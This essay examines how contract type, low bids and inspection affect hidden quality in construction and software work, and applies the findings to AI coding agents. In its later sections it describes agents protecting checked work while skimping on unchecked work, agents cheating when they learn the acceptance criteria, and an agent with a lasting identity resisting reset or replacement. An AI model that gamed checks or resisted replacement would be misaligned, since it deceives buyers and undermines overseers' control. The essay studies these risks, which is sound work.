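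The agents in *Market-Bench* (2026) played shopkeepers bidding to buy a supplier's stock. The highest bids won, so bidding low only made an agent more likely to go without stock. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) simulated sealed-bid auctions, and its main experiments had a single round with no contract to carry out afterwards. Neither paper shows an agent bidding below cost, locking in a buyer and then recovering the loss through later changes.

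The Czech reform suggests a way to test whether agents bid low because they expect to earn more from changes. Supplier agents would bid for the clinic's contract, and in half the auctions the winner could propose a price for changes after the award. If bids were lower in those auctions, the agents would be anticipating income from changes. Comparing the total the clinic paid in each half would show whether competition had returned that income to the clinic through lower bids. The agents' written plans might help distinguish deliberate low bids from miscalculations, although a plan may not include everything that influenced the bid.

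Firms that sell agents' work already have costs to cover and could use human contractors' methods directly. Suppose two sellers each quote one price for building the booking system and another for each later change, and the clinic compares the quotes assuming it will want five changes.

| | Build | Each change | Total with 5 changes | Total with 15 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | $2,000 | $200 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
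| Seller B | $1,000 | $400 | $3,000 | $7,000 |

This is a skewed bid. Seller B gains if it knows that clinics usually want fifteen changes, and it could lower its build price a little to make sure it wins. Neither seller's model needs any information about the prices.

A seller that charges for retries earns less per feature as its success rate rises. If each attempt at a feature costs the clinic $50 and half the attempts succeed, the seller earns an average of $100 per feature. At an 80% success rate, it would earn $62.50. A flat price for each finished feature makes the seller pay for its own failures, but gives it a reason to argue for an easy definition of "finished".

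Agents could also make it harder for sellers to recover losses on low bids. The software firm could charge $6,000 for deposits because a competitor would have needed $4,000 to learn the code. If a competitor's agent could learn it for $200, the firm could charge no more than about $2,700. Its $200 profit on the change would not cover a $2,000 loss on the original bid. This competition protects the clinic only if the clinic has the code. A seller that runs the booking system on its own computers and gives the clinic only a login can still charge almost as much as a new system would cost to build.

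## Whether fixed-price projects turn out worse

A fixed price gives the clinic's software firm reasons to test less and to read the word "reports" narrowly. It also gives the firm a reason to assign its best programmer, because the firm pays for any repairs needed before the clinic accepts the system. Fixed-price projects will turn out worse only if the incentive to cut corners is stronger than the incentive to avoid repairs, and some of the best software data suggest that it isn't.

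### Better ratings at an Indian vendor

*The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), the main evidence on this side, covers 100 projects completed by a leading Indian software vendor. Quality was higher under fixed-price contracts than under time-and-materials contracts, and higher quality was associated with higher profit for the vendor only when the price was fixed.

*The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, by Gopal and Koka, gives more detail on 105 projects at a Bangalore vendor, probably the same company. The vendor had about 5,000 employees, and the projects came from a random sample of those it finished over two years.

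| Average | Fixed price (61 projects) | Time-and-materials (44 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Earlier projects for the same client | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Team size | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Instability of requirements, from 1 to 5 | 2.30 | 2.15 |
| Ease of finding and training staff, from 1 to 5 | 2.62 | 2.14 |

The gap in quality is 0.31 points, or about 0.6 of a standard deviation. A gap of 0.27 points remained after Gopal and Koka adjusted for the other variables in the table, the project's length, the client's experience and several other factors.

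The ratings came from the vendor's own managers. For each project, the manager responsible for its finances answered five questions about quality, such as how reliable the software was and how much it cost to run. Gopal and Koka asked these managers rather than the clients because clients find software hard to evaluate. They checked the ratings against defect records, which existed for 46 of the projects. Managers gave lower ratings to projects with more defects in acceptance testing and more requests for modifications, so the ratings reflect some real differences in quality.

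In the same check, however, managers rated fixed-price projects 0.38 points higher than time-and-materials projects with the same number of defects and modification requests. The data cannot show whether they saw merits that defect counts miss or simply thought well of fixed-price projects. Counts of defects found in acceptance testing also leave out the faults that the testing misses, which is where a firm that shades quality would save money.

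Fixed-price projects earned the vendor more on average, but they were also larger. After adjusting for size and other differences, Gopal and Koka found that a fixed-price project earned less than a time-and-materials project, by about half of the latter's average profit. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, an analysis of 93 projects from a leading Indian vendor, likewise concludes that the choice of contract significantly affects the vendor's profit. A vendor therefore has less room for error under a fixed price, and the explanation for its better work starts from that.

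### Who gets the experienced programmer

According to *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, vendors consistently assign their better trained staff to fixed-price projects, because those are the projects on which they can lose money. To see why this could be profitable, suppose a software firm has one experienced programmer and one novice, and either of them could build a booking system for a fixed price of $40,000 or at $80 an hour.

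| | Experienced programmer | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to build the system | 500 | 600 |
| Hours repairing faults before acceptance | 50 | 250 |
| Cost to the firm per hour | $70 | $50 |
| Total cost to the firm | $38,500 | $42,500 |
| Firm's profit at the fixed price | $1,500 | −$2,500 |
| Firm's profit at the hourly rate | $5,500 | $25,500 |

If the firm has one job of each kind, it will put the experienced programmer on the fixed-price job and the novice on the hourly one. An hourly client could insist on experienced staff, but Gopal and Koka point out that clients have trouble verifying the skills of the staff they get. *Transaction Cost Economics and Industry Maturity in IT Outsourcing* (Dongus, Yetton and colleagues, 2014) also cites earlier research in which vendors assigned more trained people to fixed-price projects.

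The firm in this example cares only about faults it will have to repair at its own expense, so it gains nothing from code that the clinic's next programmer can read. But an experienced programmer may write readable code anyway, out of habit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured and unmeasured tasks would then complement each other instead of competing, and in that case strong incentives do no harm.

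Staffing less clearly explains the gap in Bangalore. Gopal and Koka adjusted for how easily the vendor could find and train people for the project, and the gap barely shrank. That may only be because the measure was poor, since it recorded how hard it was to get suitable staff and not who ended up on the team.

If staffing explains the advantage of fixed-price projects, that advantage comes partly from giving other clients less experienced teams. A vendor with ten experienced programmers and ten novices can reserve the experienced ones for fixed-price clients as long as at most half its work has a fixed price. If every client switched to a fixed price, the average team would be no better than before, unless the vendor hired or trained more people. A comparison of projects within one company can therefore show that a single client would gain by switching, but overstate the gain if all clients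 switched.

The fixed-price advantage was also larger when the two sides treated their contract more rigidly. Gopal and Koka asked managers how much flexibility there had been over payment, warranties, testing, disputes and the running of the project. Flexibility was associated with better quality on time-and-materials projects but made almost no difference on fixed-price ones. They estimated the fixed-price advantage at 0.27 points when flexibility was average, about twice that when it was one standard deviation below average, and about zero when it was one standard deviation above.

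### Buyers choose where to use a fixed price

Nobody assigned these contracts at random. If buyers use fixed prices for work that is easy to describe and inspect, fixed-price projects will look good even if the fixed price itself lowers quality somewhat. As an invented example, suppose there are 200 projects, half easy to inspect and half hard, and a fixed price lowers the quality of any project by 0.2 points.

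| | Fixed-price projects | Average quality | Time-and-materials projects | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to inspect | 80 | 4.0 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Hard to inspect | 20 | 3.2 | 80 | 3.4 |
| All | 100 | 3.84 | 100 | 3.56 |

Fixed-price projects did worse in each row but 0.28 points better overall, because buyers gave fixed-price contracts most of the easy work. The overall difference is close to the gap in Bangalore.

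Buyers do seem to choose in roughly this way. In the 394 IT contracts that Arturs Kalnins and Kyle Mayer studied, buyers tended to avoid fixed prices where quality was hard to measure. Gopal and Koka cite this work as evidence that the parties choose a type of contract partly in response to risk. In *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages all helped to explain which type of contract a project had.

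Dongus and colleagues combined 29 studies covering 6,343 outsourced IT projects to test whether uncertainty about the work made time-and-materials contracts more common. It did in the early years of the outsourcing industry, as theory predicts, but not after the industry matured. They suggest that services have become more standardised and clients better informed, which leaves less uncertainty to influence the choice of contract. Comparisons of fixed-price and time-and-materials contracts in recent projects might therefore be less biased by differences in uncertainty.

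Gopal and Koka addressed the problem in two ways. First, they found that the hazards they measured, such as unstable requirements and staff turnover, did not differ significantly between the two kinds of contract. Second, they estimated how likely each project was to have a fixed price, given what was known about it, and added a term based on that estimate to their analysis of quality. With this correction, the fixed-price advantage was 0.31 points, slightly larger than without it.

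This correction helps, but it works well only if something affects the choice of contract without also affecting quality. That condition is hard to meet here, because a client with a clear idea of what it wants is more likely to get both a fixed price and good software. Gopal and Koka also did not measure how hard each project's quality was to inspect, which is what matters in the invented example.

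Selection can also make fixed prices look worse than they deserve. A buyer who distrusts a vendor may insist on a fixed price, as the European bank did when it capped prices on contracts with unfamiliar firms. Less reliable vendors would then be more likely to have fixed-price contracts. In Bangalore, however, the fixed-price clients were the more familiar ones, with more than twice as many earlier projects.

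### Contracts with many measures

A buyer worried about unmeasured quality could try to measure it. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani, in *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*, used 55 IT outsourcing contracts to test the theory that rewarding a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. Most of the contracts aimed to reduce IT costs, which are easy to measure, but they differed in how much they emphasised improving IT quality, which is harder to measure.

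The buyers behaved much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would have advised. Contracts that also had hard-to-measure goals tended to have weaker direct incentives for the measurable goal. They also tended to have more performance measures in total, presumably because buyers tried to cover the vague goals with several imperfect measures.

Contracts with more measures had fewer satisfactory outcomes. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani report that vendors' executives often describe beating many service targets while leaving the client dissatisfied. They also give the example of Xerox, which outsourced its IT to EDS under a contract with detailed measures for many objectives but none for some less tangible ones. Some years later, Xerox felt that EDS had put too little work into the unmeasured objectives.

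The Xerox case fits the theory well. The general result is harder to interpret because the selection problem applies here too. Buyers add measures when their goals are difficult, and difficult goals are more likely to end in disappointment regardless of the number of measures. A clinic that wrote thirty acceptance criteria might be less satisfied than one that wrote twelve because it needed a more complicated system.

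### No clear difference in construction

In large construction projects, the type of contract seems to matter little. *How do contract types and incentives matter to project performance?* (Suprapto, Bakker and colleagues, 2015) analysed 113 projects with lump-sum, cost-reimbursable or partnering contracts. (In a partnering contract, the owner and contractor agree on a target cost and share any saving or overrun.) It found no difference in performance directly associated with contract type. Partnering projects tended to do better where the two sides trusted each other more and their teams worked together more closely.

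Suprapto and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar results. A survey of British construction firms found no significant link between contract type, from fixed price to cost-plus, and performance on cost, schedule or quality. A study of 318 very large industrial projects found that those with alliance contracts succeeded no more often than the rest.

A result of "no difference" from 113 projects does not rule out a fairly large one. If the three types were equally common, each would have about 38 projects, and a simple comparison between two of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is as large as the gap in Bangalore.

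The survey measured performance by efficiency, effectiveness, satisfaction and perceived success. The storeroom with crushed rubble under its floor would have done well on all four for its first four years. If fixed prices mainly affect the parts of a building that are hidden once it is finished, surveying owners and contractors soon after completion is a poor way to detect the effect.

### A fixed price is not a low price

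Critics of fixed-price contracts are often thinking of cheap ones. A clinic can pay a generous fixed price to a firm it trusts or choose the lowest of six bids, and the two projects may turn out very differently.

Data from the online marketplace vWorker make it possible to study price on its own, because bids varied a great deal and clients were free to choose among them. Jørgensen notes in *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* that nearly all the projects had a fixed price, so the data cannot show whether fixed prices are worse than hourly ones.

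In *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, Jørgensen started with records of 785,326 projects and about 4.8 million bids from 2001 to 2012. The median project price was $50. He excluded projects under $100 and those with only one bidder, where the client had no choice to make, which left 111,487. He counted a project as a failure if the client rated the work 3 or lower out of 10, or if it was cancelled after a dispute. By that standard, 28% failed.

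Jørgensen then compared clients who had chosen bidders with similar records but at different prices. He reports that choosing a bid 25% below the average went with a 9% increase in failures, but the 9% refers to the odds of failure (the ratio of failures to successes). The failure rate itself rises less, from 28% to just under 30%, or about one extra failure in every 56 projects.

The bidder's record mattered much more. A project's odds of failure were 33% higher if 15% of the bidder's earlier projects had failed rather than 5%, which would raise a 28% failure rate to about 34%. Clients who cared most about price also tended to choose bidders with worse records. Jørgensen found that 22% of projects failed when the bidder had a record typical of bidders chosen by the least price-conscious clients, compared with 30% when the record was typical of bidders chosen by the most price-conscious.

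Jørgensen found no correlation between the size of a bid and the bidder's record, so a client who picked the cheapest bid got, on average, a bidder of ordinary skill. The client's mistake was to pass over a better bidder, who might have charged no more than the rest.

Clients who always take the cheapest bid may also write poor specifications. Jørgensen checked for this by adding the client's history of failed projects to the analysis. Projects for clients with more past failures did fail more often, but the effect of a low price hardly changed.

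These figures measure shading only indirectly. About 80% of the failures in the full set of projects were cancellations, and abandoning a job is different from finishing it badly. A project would count as a success if the client did not notice the shading. That could be common, since 72% of the projects in the analysis got the top rating of 10, and Jørgensen doubts that clients could judge several aspects of quality well when they gave their ratings. The effect of a low price on quality could well be larger than its effect on recorded failures.

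### How much the lowest bidder has underestimated

A low price might do harm even when the bidder is competent, because of the winner's curse. Jørgensen gives a formula for the expected size of the mistake. It assumes that the bidders' estimates are right on average and that estimated and actual effort follow normal distributions:

expected overrun = (1 − r × s_actual / s_estimated) × (1 − w).

Here w is the chosen firm's estimate as a fraction of the average estimate, and r is the correlation between estimated and actual effort. The two s terms are the standard deviations of actual and estimated effort.

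The second bracket is how far the chosen estimate lies below the average, and the first is the share of that distance that is likely to be error. If estimates were perfect, r and the ratio of the standard deviations would both be 1, so the first bracket would be zero and a low estimate would mean the firm was efficient. If estimates were pure guesswork, r would be zero and the whole distance would be error.

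In Jørgensen's example, the correlation is 0.6, estimates vary twice as much as actual effort, and the client chooses an estimate that is half the average. The expected overrun is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

Suppose the firms bidding for the clinic's booking system estimate 700 hours on average, and the clinic chooses one that estimates 350. Only 30% of that 350-hour advantage is likely to be real, so the work should take the firm 700 − 105 = 595 hours, which is 245 more than it estimated. This shortfall is 35% of the average estimate and 70% of the firm's own. If all the bidders also tend to underestimate the work by 30% of the average estimate, the shortfall rises to 455 hours, or 65% of that average.

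The expected loss is smaller when the chosen estimate is less extreme. An estimate 25% below the average would be 525 hours, but the firm should expect to need about 648. At $60 an hour, the extra 123 hours would cost it about $7,400.

Under a fixed price, the firm has to find that money itself. It might take the loss to protect its reputation, or recover some of it through change orders, as low bidders in Turin seem to have done by renegotiating. Or it can spend fewer hours on work that the clinic won't check. Jørgensen argues that the bidder's mistake becomes the client's problem in this way because software contracts rarely describe the product completely.

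So the harm comes from a price that is both fixed and low. A well-paid firm on a fixed price can afford a second programmer to check the code, and a firm that underestimated an hourly job can ask for more hours. The firm that is 245 hours short on a fixed price can do neither. The fixed-price projects in Bangalore were not obviously underpriced, since the vendor made money on them on average, and this may be one reason they turned out well.

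### Bids and ratings in civil engineering

If low prices lead to worse work, public works with higher bids should get better ratings. Arai (2021), in *Price and quality*, compared bids with the ratings that public authorities gave to finished civil engineering works. Works with a higher bid rate (the price relative to the authority's own reference price) had significantly higher ratings.

Better firms may charge more, though, in which case paying a given firm more would not improve its work. Arai also followed 51 firms that received ratings in each of 12 years. Their ratings first fell and then rose as the bid rate increased, so a firm's cheapest jobs were not necessarily its worst. The evidence for this U-shaped pattern was weak (significant only at the 10% level).

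Some jobs are cheap because they are easy, and a firm may do them well. A contractor might also bid low for a job it badly wants, perhaps to impress a new client, and then take special care over it. Either could produce the left side of the U. The ratings have the same limitation as the surveys of construction projects, because officials can rate only work that somebody inspected.

### When an agent's budget shrinks

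An AI agent with a token cap is like the firm that bid too low, since it may have to stop before finishing the work. Suppose the three estimates the clinic's manager compared had averaged four million tokens, and she capped the winner at its estimate of two million. With the same correlation and spread as in Jørgensen's example, the job should need 3.4 million tokens, which is 1.4 million more than the agent would have.

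A reseller that won the clinic's contract with a low bid would have a reason to set such a cap. The reseller's fixed price could therefore affect the agent's work even though the agent has no information about the contract.

A tight budget can lower quality without any shading. In Sreenivas and Larson's curves, the model gets fewer answers right once the cap is low enough, whatever its priorities. The curves do not show whether a smaller budget reduces unchecked qualities more than checked ones.

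For example, suppose the earlier agent again divides its effort between the tests and readability, and each score is the square root of the effort put into it. One version always puts 80% of its effort into the tests. Another must score 8 to pass the tests, which takes 64 units of effort, and it puts the rest into readability.

| Budget | 80% on tests: test score | 80% on tests: readability | Pass mark first: test score | Pass mark first: readability |
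|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 70 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 8 | 0 |

With a large budget, the agent that works to a pass mark produces more readable code than the agent that splits its effort, because it has no reason to raise its test score past the mark. As the budget shrinks, it keeps passing the test and lets only readability fall. At 64 units, its code still passes but nobody can read it. The agent that splits its effort has by then lost 20% of each score and fails the test, so the buyer can see that something is wrong.

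Basten, Müller and colleagues note in *Impact of time pressure on software quality* that human programmers can also improve the performance others observe at the expense of quality, although research suggests that the relation between time pressure and quality is more complex than people had presumed.

To test this on agents, researchers could give the same agent the clinic's job under several caps, telling it the cap each time. They would record how many of the twelve visible checks it passed, run a held-out test for double booking, and ask a programmer who didn't know the cap to rate the code. If the visible score held steady while the other two fell as the cap tightened, the agent would be protecting the work that somebody checks.

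The order of the work could produce the same pattern by accident. An agent that builds the listed features first may run out of tokens before it reaches the protection against double booking, without having chosen to neglect it. To test for this, the researchers could put the protection at the top of the statement of work for half the agents. They could also not tell some agents about the cap, since an agent that does not know it is short of tokens has no reason to ration them. If the agents that knew about the cap skipped this unchecked work even when it was listed first, while the others built it, running out of tokens could not be the explanation.

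## Checks on shading, and which of them work on agents

A supplier short of money or tokens has most reason to cut the work that nobody checks. Buyers can respond by inspecting more, withholding payment, or giving the next job to whoever did the last one well. The best evidence on how well this works comes from a utility company in Rome that started scoring its contractors and told them only later what the scores were for.

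### A utility that scored its contractors

Acea, which supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers in the Rome area, hires contractors to maintain its power grid. Before 2007 it chose them on price alone, and its engineers visited the sites and wrote memos. After several fatal accidents, Acea replaced the memos with a scoring system. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) covers ten years of that system.

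From October 16, 2007, the engineers carried tablets with a fixed list of 136 items, covering materials, machinery, site safety and the workers' legal status. They marked each item as pass, fail or impossible to inspect, and a typical visit produced 34 scores. To limit corruption, Acea drew the sites at random each week and drew each team of three from a pool of about twelve engineers. A contractor's rating was the weighted share of items it had passed in the previous 12 months, with weights from 2 to 10.

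For two months the contractors did not know what the ratings were for. On December 20, 2007, Acea announced that it intended to use them to award contracts. Over the next 13 months it held four more meetings, where it told each firm its own rating and showed everyone the spread of ratings. The first auctions to use the ratings came in mid-2010 and weighted price at 75% and the rating at 25%. After about a year, Acea returned to price alone because the contractors complained and the rule's legality was in doubt, but it let its inspectors suspend work if they found major problems.

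| Share of items passed | Before the announcement | After it, before rated auctions | During rated auctions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution of the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

Overall, contractors passed about 25% of items before the announcement, more than 80% before the first rated auction, and about 90% in the long run. Inspection alone seems to have done little, since the pass rate was still low when engineers were scoring the work but contractors saw no consequences. However, this baseline covers only two months.

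Acea's contracts had always included penalties, but it never enforced them because the Italian courts were so inefficient. Many of the failures were therefore probably unpunished breaches rather than shading in the strict sense. The same firms improved within months, so they were evidently able to do better. The pass rate jumped by about 20 points at the first announcement, whether or not the analysis adjusts for which firm did the work. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016), an earlier version of the study, also concluded that the main force was moral hazard, meaning that suppliers had been taking advantage of weak oversight.

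### Whether only the audited items improved

The contractors did aim at the score. Before the announcement, they were less likely to pass items with higher weights. Afterwards, each extra point of weight was associated with a pass rate about one percentage point higher. Contractors were also about seven percentage points more likely to pass items that engineers thought could be fixed within a month, such as missing helmets and warning signs, than items that would take longer, such as inadequate machinery.

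But the improvement went beyond what the ratings measured. Andreyanov and colleagues compared Acea's blackouts, which did not count towards the ratings, with those of other large electricity distributors. After the announcement, the time an average Acea customer spent in long blackouts fell by about 43 minutes a year relative to the others. Leakage from Acea's water network, where contractors were not rated, did not change.

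Blackouts depend on the work that the engineers were scoring, so the fall in blackouts does not show what happened to qualities missing from the list. Acea had tried to include everything relevant in its 136 items, which left contractors few places to cut quality. More maintenance may also explain part of the fall. Planned power cuts rose by about 20 minutes a year, which suggests that maintenance increased, and this would reduce blackouts even if the contractors worked no better than before.

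### Why better work cost Acea no more

Bids in Acea's auctions fell after the announcement by 6–7% of the maximum price, relative to other buyers' auctions, even though passing more items costs a contractor money and so could have raised bids. Only firms with a current Acea job could earn a rating, so firms bid low to win those jobs. Once most of them had good ratings, bids returned to roughly their old level.

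Bids fell again when Acea began using the ratings to choose winners. Andreyanov and colleagues show that this drop would be puzzling if firms differed only in cost. The firm with the lowest costs would win under either rule and expect the same total profit, so the buyer would have to pay for the extra quality. The result can change if some firms have lower costs while others work more carefully.

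Suppose firm A can do a job for €70,000 and firm B for €80,000, and the maximum price is €100,000. In a price-only auction, A wins by bidding just under €80,000. Under Acea's formula, three rating points were worth one percentage point of the maximum price, or €1,000 here. If B's rating is 18 points higher than A's, A has to bid €6,000 less to win, just under €74,000. If B's rating is 36 points higher, B can win at just under €82,000, and the buyer pays slightly more than in the price-only auction for a better contractor.

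Andreyanov and colleagues estimated the balance of these effects from 34 rated auctions held in early 2011. Compared with price-only auctions, the ratings raised the winner's costs by about 0.5% of the maximum price and cut its profit by about 0.2%. The estimated increase in the price Acea paid, about 0.2%, was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures leave out what the firms had already spent on improving their ratings. Acea got better work for almost no extra money partly because its contractors bore the cost, which helps explain why they opposed the system.

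The blackout reduction was worth about €6.6 million a year. Even if the ratings had caused all of the worst fall in discounts, they would have cost Acea about €2.2 million a year. The further estimate of €3.5–5.3 million in safety benefits is much less convincing. It relies on a rule of thumb linking small safety lapses to deaths, and it assumes every fatal accident kills all four workers on a site. That implies two or three lives saved a year, but a search of local newspapers found only four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years.

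### Inspecting an agent's work

Inspection is the easiest of these checks to apply to an agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent caring about anything. If the clinic's manager finds that two clients can book the same slot, she can send the code back. She doesn't have to choose a random sample of sites, because she can run the same test on every version for very little money, provided that somebody has thought of it.

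Inspectors can also test the agent's own tests. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a mutation check, which runs the agent's tests once on working code, where they should pass, and again after replacing the relevant code with a version that does nothing. Any test that still passes can't tell working code from code that does nothing. This would catch an agent that padded its work with empty tests, but it doesn't show whether the tests can detect subtler faults. For example, a test that books a single appointment would fail when the booking code does nothing, so it would pass the mutation check, but it wouldn't detect double bookings.

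SWE Atlas uses rubrics to judge qualities that no test can measure. Each rubric is a list of yes-or-no questions written by professional engineers, which a second model answers after reading the agent's work. When the task was to reorganise existing code without changing what it did, the questions covered whether the agent had removed duplicated code and old definitions. Every model would have passed 60–80% of these tasks on the tests alone, but pass rates on the essential rubric items were roughly 15 to 40 points lower. On test-writing tasks, the gap between the mutation check and the rubrics was about 10 to 15 points.

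Rubrics can therefore check the readability of the code, which is part of what the clinic's twelve checks missed. The gap is weak evidence of shading, because SWE Atlas did not test whether the agents would have tidied the code more thoroughly if they had expected someone to inspect it.

An expert has to write a rubric for each job, and the clinic has no expert. Its manager might instead ask a cheap model whether the agent's work is complete. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested how well this works on 154 software repairs by GPT-5.4. Of these, 101 failed official tests that the reviewers could not see, and in 76 of those the agent had left something out. In one case, the agent had to make Django reject anything other than true or false. It added a check that looked sensible, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to "true", so Django still accepted 1.

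Reviewers who saw only the changed code missed most omissions, since the code does not show what is absent. The smallest reviewer accepted all nine omissions in one set. Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers an organised but unchecked summary of the task's requirements, the changes and what might be missing. In a separate condition, the reviewers also learned the results of the official tests. The table shows results for four of the six reviewers on 122 repairs, 90 of them defective.

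| Reviewer | Summary only: bad repairs rejected | Summary only: good repairs rejected | With test results: bad repairs rejected | With test results: good repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72 billion) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the summary alone, the reviewers differed mainly in how often they rejected repairs. Larger models were not reliably better. In the results on the right, a perfect score means only that the reviewer read the test results correctly, because the official tests also defined which repairs were good.

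A real buyer has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also tried an automatic procedure without them. A model writes a new test for the job, and the procedure keeps the test only if the unrepaired code fails it. Rejecting a repair that failed such a test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. The procedure sent cases that the tests could not settle to the small Llama model.

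Overall, the procedure rejected 76% of the bad repairs and 66% of the good ones. About 74% of all the repairs were bad, compared with about 76% of the rejected ones, so a rejection gave the buyer almost no information about whether a repair was bad. The true performance may be somewhat better, because the repairs came from the collection in which OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests, and some repairs counted as bad may have been correct.

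False rejections cost less with an agent than with a builder, who would have to break up a sound floor. But a clinic that sent back two thirds of its good code would pay for a lot of pointless rework, some of which would introduce new faults. The most useful reviewer for the clinic is therefore one that can run a test, such as sending two simultaneous requests for the same slot, and report the result.

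### Retained payment, warranties and bonds

A buyer who cannot inspect everything can make the supplier pay for faults that appear later. A retention clause lets her withhold part of the price for an agreed period after completion. A warranty obliges the supplier to repair faults during such a period. Under a performance bond, a third party, usually an insurer or bank, promises to pay up to a stated sum if the supplier does not carry out the contract.

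Suppose repainting the storeroom would cost $4,000. Skipping a coat saves the contractor $1,500, so a warranty deters him only if he thinks the paint has at least a 37.5% chance of peeling before the warranty expires. A one-year warranty is useless here, because the paint takes three winters to peel. Retention for the same year has the same weakness, but the owner already holds the money, so she doesn't have to sue the contractor to get it. Acea's experience suggests that this matters. The courts were too slow to enforce the penalties in its contracts, and the penalties did not stop contractors from failing three quarters of the items.

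A bond mainly protects the owner against a contractor who goes bankrupt or abandons the job. The owner would have trouble claiming on it for a thin coat of paint that met the specification. The bond may still discourage shading a little, because an issuer that expects to lose money on careless contractors has a reason to charge them more or refuse them.

None of these affects the model that writes the clinic's code, but they can affect the firm that sells its work. If the reseller has to pay $9,000 whenever a hidden fault surfaces under warranty, it gains from paying a programmer $500 to read the code if this lowers the chance of such a claim by more than about six percentage points. It might also choose a better model or allow it more tokens. As with a builder, this works only if the clinic can trace the fault to the reseller and the reseller still exists when the fault appears. It has little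 effect on an anonymous seller that can close its account and open another.

The company that trained the model is one step further from the warranty claims, but it still has a commercial reason to correct quality shading in training. A reseller that keeps losing money on claims can switch to another company's model.

### Reputation and repeat business

Reputation can deter faults that appear after every warranty has run out, if the supplier still wants work by then. In a 2000 paper, Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo looked for its effects in 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. They found that the type of contract and the split of cost overruns varied with signs of reputation, such as the firm's age and its history with the client. Younger firms tended to work more under fixed prices and to bear more of the overruns. This fits the idea that clients trust established firms more, but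 it does not show that those firms wrote better software.

A track record helps a buyer choose a good supplier, and it gives the supplier a reason to do good work now. In Jørgensen's marketplace data, a bidder's past failures predicted trouble better than a low price did. Choosing by track record carries over to agents fairly easily, because a buyer can compare models' past performance. But she needs to know that the model behind the name is still the same one, and she needs more than a few jobs to judge by. In SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own software succeeded in 43% of individual attempts, but in all three attempts on only 29% of the tasks.

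The second benefit is harder to reproduce with agents. Thousands of copies of a model may be working at once, and the copy that leaves out the protection against double booking will not be around when the clinic finds out. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes a ledger that would record a long-lived personal agent's identity, length of service and past performance. Its reputation score would be based on verified results, and a good score would earn it more computing power and more authority, starting with reading files and rising to spending money. Audits would be random, and resetting the agent's memory would erase its standing.

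Su argues that an agent will work harder when it has future jobs to consider, and derives how much it must value them. Suppose somebody checks half the agent's jobs and awards a 10-point bonus for each success they verify. Careless work takes 1 point of effort and succeeds 60% of the time, while careful work takes 3 and succeeds 80% of the time. After subtracting effort, the agent averages 2 points a job by being careless and 1 by being careful. If a verified failure ends the bonuses permanently, Su's formula implies that the agent will be careful as long as it values the next job at least half as much as the present one.

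The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that a careless job always ends the bonuses and a careful job never does. With these numbers, a careless job ends them 20% of the time and a careful one 10%. When both risks are included, no agent that values future jobs less than the present one would choose to be careful. Reputation can still work, but it needs better checking or larger rewards than the formula implies.

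Most of Su's evidence comes from a simulation, in which the full system lowered the share of success claims that were false from 33% to 11.5%. But the simulated agents followed equations that made them respond to incentives. Removing the reward for long service changed almost nothing because, Su explains, the other incentives there were already strong enough. The gains came mainly from giving difficult jobs to stronger models and granting agents the permissions they needed.

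Su also ran 240 trials with two real models on 60 short tasks. In half the trials, the instructions said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. The smaller model's success rate was 90% without this message and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was little room for improvement, because the model already solved every task in three of the four groups. A second change, which sent valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger token budget and allowed one retry after a failed check, raised success to 100% at almost five times the cost. That gain isn't evidence about the effect of reputation.

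The message promised a bonus that did not exist, and the agents kept no record from one task to the next. By contrast, the models in Malenfant's game often responded to stated payoffs, and the agents in Vaid's experiment cheated much more when they learned what would count as accepted. Information about how someone will judge the current job seems to affect models more reliably than talk of a career. None of these studies tested whether a real model takes more care when it has a lasting record to protect.

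Su recognises that making the idea work carries a danger, because an agent that gains from keeping its identity also has a reason to avoid being reset or replaced. An agent with access to the client's email and bank account could do more harm in resisting replacement than a contractor fighting to keep a client, who is a nuisance at worst. Su proposes granting authority slowly and keeping resets easy.

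### When the check becomes the target

The main objection to adding checks is that suppliers will learn to satisfy each new one. Acea's contractors did shift their effort towards the items with the highest weights. An agent might likewise learn to write code that scores well on a rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues published their tasks and the grading model's instructions, which helps others verify the results but also lets developers train on the published material.

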